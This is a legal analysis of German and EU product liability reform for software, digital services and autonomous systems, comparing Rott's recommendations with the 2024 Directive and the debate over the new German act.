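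### Illustration: a flood in a smart home

The following invented case shows how the proposals differ. An electronic water valve opens while the owner is away, and the water ruins furniture worth €8,000. The valve's maker, another firm that makes an app, and a company that manages the home's systems remotely each blame the other two. Experts consider the valve, the app and the remote management about equally likely to be the cause.

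| Rule | What the owner must prove | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Law in 2018 | A particular firm's defect or fault, and that it caused the flood, to the judge's full conviction | No compensation |
| Manufacturers must prove that their products were safe | Causation | A maker that cannot prove safety is treated as having supplied a defective product, but the claim may still fail on causation |
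| More likely than not | That one firm's defect or fault probably caused the flood | No compensation at one third each; a claim against any firm whose share exceeds one half |
| Duty to keep logs | As above, but the makers must produce their records | The logs may identify the cause, and a maker without logs may have to disprove a defect |
| Joint liability of possible wrongdoers | That the flood came from the connected system | Any firm covered by the rule pays in full and seeks contributions from the others |

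Reversing the burden of proof would only partly solve the problem of several possible manufacturers, though Rott says it would solve it. German law makes several people jointly liable if each acted wrongfully and the only open question is whose act caused the damage. Legal scholars extend this rule to defective products. If neither maker could prove that its product was safe, both products would count as defective, and the owner could sue either maker. But the rule eases only the proof of causation, and the owner still could not prove that the service company had made a mistake. As long as that company may have caused the flood, the two makers can argue that neither of them did. Rott's separate proposal for strict liability for service providers would narrow this gap.

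The lower standard of proof helps claimants who have fairly good evidence against one firm, but it too is no help when the suspected firms are equally likely to be responsible. Logs are more useful in that case, because they can show that one firm is more likely to be responsible than the others.

Rott therefore treats joint liability of all possible wrongdoers as a fallback, in case easier proof and logging are not enough. It would be incompatible with the 1985 Directive, and he calls it a paradigm shift, since a firm might have to pay even though its product worked perfectly. He suggests limiting it to makers of components intended to work together, or to manufacturers and the service providers they have authorised. In the illustration, the app's maker would not be jointly liable if the valve had not been designed to work with outside apps, nor would a service company that no manufacturer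 had authorised. The nearest existing rule is American market share liability, under which makers of interchangeable products can be liable according to their share of the market. Rott's version would go much further, because it would cover products that are not interchangeable, such as a valve and an app.

Some lawyers proposed making an autonomous system itself liable, as an "e-person" with its own assets. Rott acknowledges that this could spare claimants from finding out who had influenced the system. But he insists that it must not relieve the manufacturer of liability, because the manufacturer would then have less reason to prevent defects.

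### The €500 threshold and the €85 million cap

Even if the owner in the illustration won under the Product Liability Act, she would receive only €7,500. Germany, like most member states, deducted €500 from every claim for property damage, so someone who lost €510 received €10. Britain and the Netherlands treated the €500 as a minimum loss and allowed recovery of the full €510. The threshold was meant to keep small disputes out of court, and member states could not abolish it on their own.

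Rott's fifth recommendation is to abolish the €500 threshold at EU level. In Germany it does not serve its purpose, because consumers can sue for the missing €500 under section 823 anyway. He also points to the out-of-court dispute bodies introduced by a 2013 EU directive, although most German businesses can decline to take part in their procedures. The threshold did not apply to personal injury, so abolishing it would also end arguments about whether a loss is property damage or personal injury. In *Veedfald*, the Danish court had asked this about the loss of a donor kidney, and the EU Court left the answer to national law. Rott regards the loss as an injury to health, because the patient's condition could not improve without the kidney.

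The same recommendation would remove the German cap of €85 million on a manufacturer's total liability for deaths and injuries caused by identical products with the same defect. The Directive let states choose such a cap, an option Germany had pressed for to make the risk calculable and insurable. Rott replies that most member states managed without one. The cap also did not protect German manufacturers when their products injured people abroad, because those cases fell under the law of the country where the damage occurred.

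No case seems to have reached the cap. Rott thinks a digital product might reach it if it controlled a large installation such as a power station. A faulty update to thousands of medical devices might also reach it, since every copy would contain the same defect. If 5,000 people were injured, the €85 million cap would allow an average of €17,000 each.

### Time limits and missing backups

Consumers had three years to sue from the time they knew, or should have known, of the damage, the defect and the manufacturer. All claims under the Directive expired ten years after the manufacturer had put the product into circulation, even if the damage had not yet appeared. Rott's sixth recommendation is to extend the ten-year period considerably, for instance to 30 years, at least in the areas where it causes problems, which he sees as medicines, chemicals, genetically modified food and nanotechnology.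 He cites the English asbestos cases as an example of harm that appears late. The European Parliament had supported 20 years for hidden defects, but the Council did not adopt it.

Rott says the ten-year limit should cause no difficulty for digital products. This is plausible for phones and most apps. Because he treats updates as separate products, a faulty update would also start its own ten-year period. His view is less convincing for cars, door locks and heating controls, which people may use for longer than ten years. A flaw in their original software could cause damage after the claim had expired. Rott himself recognises that products can have long lifetimes when he calls for security updates throughout a product's usual lifetime.

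Consumers who lose data face a further reduction if they did not make regular backups, because courts treat this as contributory negligence. When people still used tape cassettes, it only reduced the compensation. By 2018 some lawyers thought it should exclude the claim altogether, but in 2010 the Higher Regional Court of Koblenz had put the user's share of responsibility at two thirds. That would leave a consumer who lost €3,000 with a claim for €1,000, before any deduction for the threshold. Early on, courts also treated software without a backup function as defective, so the user is not always solely responsible. Rott accepts these reductions and makes no recommendation on them, although they could remove much of the benefit of protecting data under Article 9.

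### Compulsory insurance

Because a claim is worth little if the manufacturer cannot pay, Rott's seventh recommendation is compulsory product liability insurance. He supports it with the case of Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French maker of breast implants. From 2001 PIP largely used cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved material. Many implants tore or leaked, causing inflammation, and women needed operations to remove them. The scandal affected about 300,000 women worldwide, including about 5,000 in Germany. PIP would have been liable under product liability law, but it became insolvent in 2011.

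Rott wants the required cover to depend on the type of product and how widely it is used. The EU's 2017 regulation on medical devices already requires manufacturers to have financial cover appropriate to the risk, the type of device and the size of the firm. Austria requires manufacturers and importers of all products to provide for claims through insurance or other suitable means. Many manufacturers have insurance anyway, so Rott argues that the lack of a duty to have cover benefits only those who save money at the expense of consumers and competitors. Insurers could also reward precautions with lower premiums. He does not say how much prices would rise, and gives no figures for small software firms, whose risks an insurer may find hard to estimate.

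The PIP case shows that a duty to insure is not enough. France already had such a duty, and PIP had a policy with Allianz France. But the insurer compensated only patients living in France, which excluded the women in Germany, and German and French courts upheld this restriction. Rott reports the restriction, but his recommendation does not require insurers to cover victims in every member state.

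## The German debate since 2018 and the new product liability law

Rott's report was part of a wider German debate about autonomous systems. Participants disagreed about how much harm existing law leaves uncompensated and who should pay for it. Their differences show in a hypothetical case where a cleaning robot in a shopping centre knocks over a customer. An attentive human cleaner would have noticed her, but such robots cause fewer accidents overall than human cleaners.

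### Rival positions on autonomous systems

Digitaler Neustart ("digital restart"), a working group of the state justice ministries led by North Rhine-Westphalia, considered the existing principles of German liability law largely sufficient. Section 823 of the Civil Code is not tied to a particular technology, and courts can adapt duties of care to new machines. The injured customer could sue the shopping centre for careless supervision of the robot or the manufacturer for its faulty design. Rott partly agrees, since he considers a claim under section 823(1) hardly more difficult than one under strict liability. But the customer receives no compensation if the centre supervised the robot properly and she cannot prove a design defect.

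Gerhard Wagner, a professor of private law at Humboldt University in Berlin, wants to adapt the law cautiously. In *Produkthaftung für autonome Systeme* (2017) he concentrates on the manufacturer, because the user of an autonomous system no longer controls how it behaves. He argues that courts should ask whether the system as a whole is safe enough, rather than whether a careful human would have avoided the accident. His reasons are that robots make different mistakes from people and that a manufacturer can only change the program that runs every unit. Rott treats correct human conduct as the minimum, so the cleaning robot is probably defective under his approach but may not be under Wagner's. Wagner's test rewards manufacturers for reducing the total number of accidents, but it can leave a victim to bear the loss from an accident that a human would have avoided.

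The technology lawyer Herbert Zech treats liability as a way of controlling risk in *Liability for AI* (2021). Under a fault-based rule, a firm pays only if a court can name a precaution it should have taken, and with a new technology nobody may know yet what that precaution is. Under strict liability, the firm pays either way, so it has a reason to look for better precautions and to use the technology less where it remains dangerous. Zech wants to make whoever controls the risk liable, and considers social insurance for cases in which nobody can tell who that is. Rott argues for making digital service providers strictly liable on a different ground, that consumers cannot distinguish a software error from an employee's mistake.

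Anna Beckers and Gunther Teubner go furthest. In *Three Liability Regimes for Artificial Intelligence* (2021) they describe a responsibility gap: a system may make a wrong decision even though its manufacturer and its user have both met their duties. They propose a separate regime for each of three situations:

- If someone delegates a task to a system that decides for itself, that person is liable for its wrongful decisions, much as an employer is for an employee's.
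- If people and algorithms work together so closely that nobody can separate their contributions, the enterprise or network behind them is liable.
- If many interconnected systems cause damage that nobody can trace to one of them, a fund financed by the industry pays.

The size of this gap depends on what counts as a defect. Rott narrows it by treating a self-learning system that learns something dangerous as defective from the start, which makes the manufacturer liable in many of the cases for which Beckers and Teubner want a new regime. Wagner's test leaves more of these cases in the gap.

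### Operator liability and electronic personhood

Rott's plan would not make the shopping centre strictly liable, because the centre uses the robot for its own cleaning and does not supply a digital service to the customer. The centre could be strictly liable under a rule that an expert group appointed by the European Commission recommended in *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and other emerging digital technologies* (2019). The rule would cover people who operate technologies that typically threaten significant harm in public places. An operator is someone who controls the risk and benefits from the operation. That could be the shopping centre, which decides when and where to use the robot (the "frontend operator"), or a firm that continuously shapes the robot's functions from its servers (the "backend operator"). Whichever has more control over the risk would be liable.

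The European Parliament developed the idea in a resolution of 20 October 2020, which included a draft regulation. Operators of AI systems listed as high-risk would be strictly liable unless they proved force majeure, and they would need insurance. Operators of other AI systems would be liable unless they could show that they were not at fault. The draft capped compensation at €2 million for death and injury and €1 million for damage to property, whereas Rott wanted to abolish caps.

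Both approaches cover a firm that runs a risky system for consumers from its servers. A company that monitors burglar alarms remotely supplies a digital service, so Rott's rule would apply to it, but the expert group's rule probably would not, because an alarm poses little danger to the public. The expert group's rule would probably cover the cleaning robot if it is heavy enough to cause serious injuries, but Rott's would not. Operator liability also requires only that the operation caused harm, even without a defect. Rott describes his rule as parallel to product liability, which suggests that the service would have to be defective.

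In other respects the expert group's proposals were similar to Rott's. It wanted manufacturers to build logging into their technology. If a log was missing, courts would presume whatever it would have helped to prove. The group also favoured joint liability for firms whose products and services form a single commercial and technological unit. Rott's fallback proposal similarly limited joint liability to makers of components intended to work together.

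In February 2017, the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider making the most sophisticated autonomous robots "electronic persons". Injured people would then claim against the robot itself, and compensation would come from assets or insurance that others had provided for it. More than 150 experts opposed this in an open letter in April 2018. Rott insisted that the manufacturer must remain liable, so that it still has a reason to prevent defects. If the robot alone were liable, the injured person would also bear any costs beyond its assets. For example, assets of €100,000 could not cover years of nursing care.

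The expert group considered legal personality unnecessary because people and companies could be held responsible for the harm. By 2020 the Parliament agreed. Beckers and Teubner also reject full personality, but would give algorithms a limited legal status so that courts can attribute the algorithms' decisions to their users.

### The abandoned AI Liability Directive

In September 2022 the Commission proposed a new product liability directive and an AI Liability Directive for claims under national fault-based law. The Commission did not propose strict liability for operators, but planned to review the need for it later. Under the AI Liability Directive, courts could have ordered the disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems. If a claimant proved that the defendant was at fault, and the fault had probably influenced what the system did, the court could have presumed that the fault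 caused it. This would have eased the proof of causation, which Rott saw as the main obstacle under section 823.

The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Wagner approves of the withdrawal in a written statement for the Bundestag's legal affairs committee, published in the Bundestag's *Anlagenkonvolut zum Wortprotokoll der 31. Sitzung vom 13. April 2026* (2026). He accepts that product liability does not cover some of the harm AI causes, such as violations of personality rights. In his view, national tort law is better suited to these cases because courts must weigh personality rights against freedom of information.

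Wagner sees a gap in the rules on evidence. Claimants under the new product liability law can demand documents from the other side, but apparently not if they base a claim about the same product on section 823. He wants a general right to evidence in all civil proceedings.

### The 2024 Directive and Rott's recommendations

Directive (EU) 2024/2853 (the 2024 Directive) applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The Amtsblatt der Europäischen Union's *Berichtigung der Richtlinie (EU) 2024/2853* (2026), a notice in the EU's official journal, corrected the original wording, which read "after 9 December". Without the correction, neither the old directive nor the new one would have covered products that reached the market on 9 December. The date of the accident does not matter, so if a heating control sold in 2025 fails in 2030 and damages the house, the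 owner must still rely on the old rules, including the €500 threshold.

The following table compares the 2024 Directive with the seven recommendations in which Rott proposed changes to product liability law.

| Rott's recommendation | 2024 Directive | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Name software as a product | Names software, however the supplier provides it | Met |
| 2. Make digital service providers strictly liable | Covers digital services that a product needs for one of its functions, but not services in general | Partly met |
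| 3a. Make manufacturers prove that their products were safe | Leaves the burden of proof with the claimant, but adds presumptions | Not met |
| 3b. Lower the standard of proof and require logs | Lowers the standard in difficult cases; requires disclosure, but not logs | Partly met |
| 4. Protect consumers' data | Covers destroyed or corrupted data not used for professional purposes | Met |
| 5. Abolish the €500 threshold and the €85 million cap | Contains neither | Met |
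| 6. Extend the ten-year limit considerably | Allows 25 years for injuries that appear late, otherwise ten | Partly met |
| 7. Make insurance compulsory | Does not require it, but lets states set up compensation schemes | Not met |

The preamble to the 2024 Directive expressly includes software that runs in the cloud. Rott had to infer this from the *Veedfald* judgment, which concerned a damaged kidney. The Directive still doesn't cover free and open-source software that its developers supply non-commercially.

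Information is not a product under the new law, so Rott's distinction between control software and a guide to mushrooms still matters. The Court of Justice made a similar distinction under the 1985 Directive in *Krone* (2021), where a reader had followed a newspaper's advice to leave grated horseradish on her skin for hours, when the author had meant minutes. Wagner concludes that a company whose chatbot gives grossly wrong medical advice is not liable under the new rules either, even if the user falls ill as a result.

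A digital service counts as a component if a product could not perform one of its functions without it. The preamble's examples include a service that regulates the temperature of a smart fridge. The manufacturer is liable for such a service if it supplies the service itself or has agreed to its connection with the product. The service provider can also be liable, as the maker of a component. Merely making it technically possible to connect other firms' services does not count as agreement.

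The new law covers many of the cases that concerned Rott, but not all. If an independent firm controls a home's heating and an employee enters the wrong setting, the firm's software is not defective, and the owner may still have to prove fault. Rott did not want consumers to have to distinguish between defective software and an employee's mistake.

Christiane Wendehorst, a law professor in Vienna, also sees uncertainty about where products end and services begin. In her statement to the committee, she asked the German legislature to clarify that all "digital products" under the Civil Code also count as products for liability purposes. Otherwise it would be unclear whether the makers of online games and social media are liable if their design causes addiction or depression.

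Courts must now consider how a product's ability to learn after sale affects its safety. According to the preamble, manufacturers that design a product that can develop unexpected behaviour remain liable for the harm it causes. They also cannot argue that a defect arose after sale if it results from software or updates under their control. Rott had tried to reach this result by interpreting the 1985 Directive, without asking for an amendment.

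The government bill, however, retains the development-risk defence, which Germany could have abolished only for particular kinds of product and for reasons of public interest. Wagner supports keeping it because he knows of no case in 40 years in which a German manufacturer used it successfully. The vzbv expects self-learning systems to make the defence more important and wants a fund to compensate consumers whose claims fail because of it.

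Once a claimant has made a claim plausible, the court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. If the defendant does not comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. It also presumes a defect after an obvious malfunction in normal use, or if the product breached mandatory safety requirements intended to prevent that kind of damage. Wagner points out that this last rule contradicts another part of the Directive, where a breach of safety law appears to be a defect in itself. He expects the Court of Justice to resolve the contradiction.

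A further presumption applies in technically complex cases. If proof remains excessively difficult despite disclosure, the claimant only has to show that a defect or the causal link is likely. This is close to the lower standard of proof that Rott wanted as a fallback, but it is limited to these difficult cases, and the defendant can rebut the presumption.

These rules would help the owner whose furniture was ruined when an electronic water valve opened. She could demand records from the valve's maker, the app's maker and the firm that manages her home's systems. If all three complied and experts still considered each equally likely to be responsible, she probably could not show that any one of them was the likely cause. But if the valve's maker had agreed to the connection of the app and the remote management, it would be liable for a defect in any of the three, and she would not have to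 identify the source. She would also receive the full €8,000 instead of €7,500.

Wagner expects few large claims for lost data. Consumers can recover the cost of replacing an e-book, even if they do not buy it again, but German law does not compensate the sentimental value of damaged property. The Directive would have allowed Germany to make an exception for data. The government decided against it, and Wagner agrees, because the law would otherwise protect deleted photographs better than a burnt album. Rott's fourth recommendation has therefore become law, but the problem of valuing family photographs remains unsolved.

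The Directive sets a time limit of 25 years for injuries that appear late, close to the 30 years Rott had suggested. For property damage the limit remains ten years, although a substantial modification starts a new period. If an unmodified smart lock fails in its twelfth year and lets burglars in, the owner has no claim under the Directive.

The many matches do not show that Rott influenced the legislation. The Commission was already examining software and autonomous systems before his report appeared, and its expert group independently made several of the same recommendations, which gave them official backing. In its April 2026 statement on the German bill, the vzbv itself cites the expert group but not Rott. Wagner, Wendehorst and the German Chamber of Industry and Commerce (DIHK) do not mention him in their statements either.

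### The German act and its critics

The government adopted its bill on 17 December 2025. According to the Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), the Bundesrat, which represents the states, decided on its comments on 30 January 2026. The Bundestag vote was scheduled for 8 October, and a coalition press release, *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), confirms that the act passed that week. According to Nicolas, the new act completely replaces the 1989 Product Liability Act and applies from 9 December 2026.

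The bill followed the Directive closely, as business groups had demanded. The insurers' association GDV considered this essential because it thought the Directive already shifted the balance too far against manufacturers. The industry federation BDI (2026) wanted courts to interpret the new rules narrowly and give trade secrets stronger protection.

The DIHK raised the most detailed objections in the Bundestag papers. It expected that companies would document even their failed tests and the changes that followed, because a claimant could otherwise use an abandoned test against them. It also feared that competitors could use a lawsuit to obtain trade secrets. A court can punish misuse with a fine of up to €100,000 or up to six months' detention, but a secret may be worth much more. Courts in Austria and France can allow only a neutral expert or the judge to see such secrets, and the DIHK wanted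 Germany to adopt the Austrian model.

The DIHK has another concern about small manufacturers. If a German firm builds foreign software into its device, an injured consumer will find that firm the easiest to sue. The firm must then try to recover the money abroad, for instance in the United States, where courts have largely rejected product liability for software. Rott excluded this supply-chain problem from his study. The DIHK also predicts higher prices but gives no estimate.

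Wagner considers most of the business criticism too late. In his view, companies should have raised it in Brussels, because Germany has to implement the Directive and may not correct it. He does support the demand for confidential proceedings, which he considers urgently needed. Wendehorst doubts that a minimal implementation helps business at all. Outside the Directive's scope, courts can still extend liability under section 823, including by reversing the burden of proof, and companies cannot easily predict the result.

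The academics criticized how the new law treats work equipment. It excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes and any data used for professional purposes. The consumer lawyer Martin Schmidt-Kessel objected that this also affects employees, whom German law had treated as consumers. He wanted to exclude only property and data used in self-employed work. For a phone that holds both private and work data, Wendehorst proposed considering which use predominates.

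In its lobby register entry *Umfassende und verbraucherfreundliche Regelungen zur Produkthaftung schaffen* (2026), the vzbv called for a right to information before a lawsuit begins. The Directive allows states to create such a right, but the bill provides for disclosure only during proceedings. Wagner sees little need to go further, arguing that companies with good evidence will show it voluntarily to deter hopeless claims, and that claimants can sue if a company refuses. The option to sue is less reassuring for a consumer with a small loss, who must risk the costs of a lawsuit before seeing the evidence. The vzbv also wanted claimants to be able to obtain information from market surveillance authorities, but Wagner doubts that full harmonisation permits this.

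The vzbv's other main concern was defendants who cannot pay or cannot be found. It described people who suffered severe burns from heated insoles bought on Amazon and Shein, a family that lost almost everything in a fire caused by a robot vacuum cleaner, and an exploding massage gun that caused about €60,000 of damage. In the first two cases, the victims or their lawyers could not at first reach the sellers in China or the manufacturers. In the third, the manufacturer was unknown. Rott was mainly concerned with the difficulty of proving a hidden software fault, whereas these consumers had trouble finding someone to sue.

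The new law adds defendants. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, consumers can claim against the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative in the EU, and under certain conditions against fulfilment companies and online marketplaces. But the vzbv warns that some representatives are letterbox companies or do not exist. It wants representatives to be certified and to hold enough money to pay claims, with a privately financed compensation fund if gaps remain. Wagner suggests compulsory liability insurance for authorised representatives, which would extend Rott's seventh recommendation to a group of defendants that the 1985 Directive did not cover.
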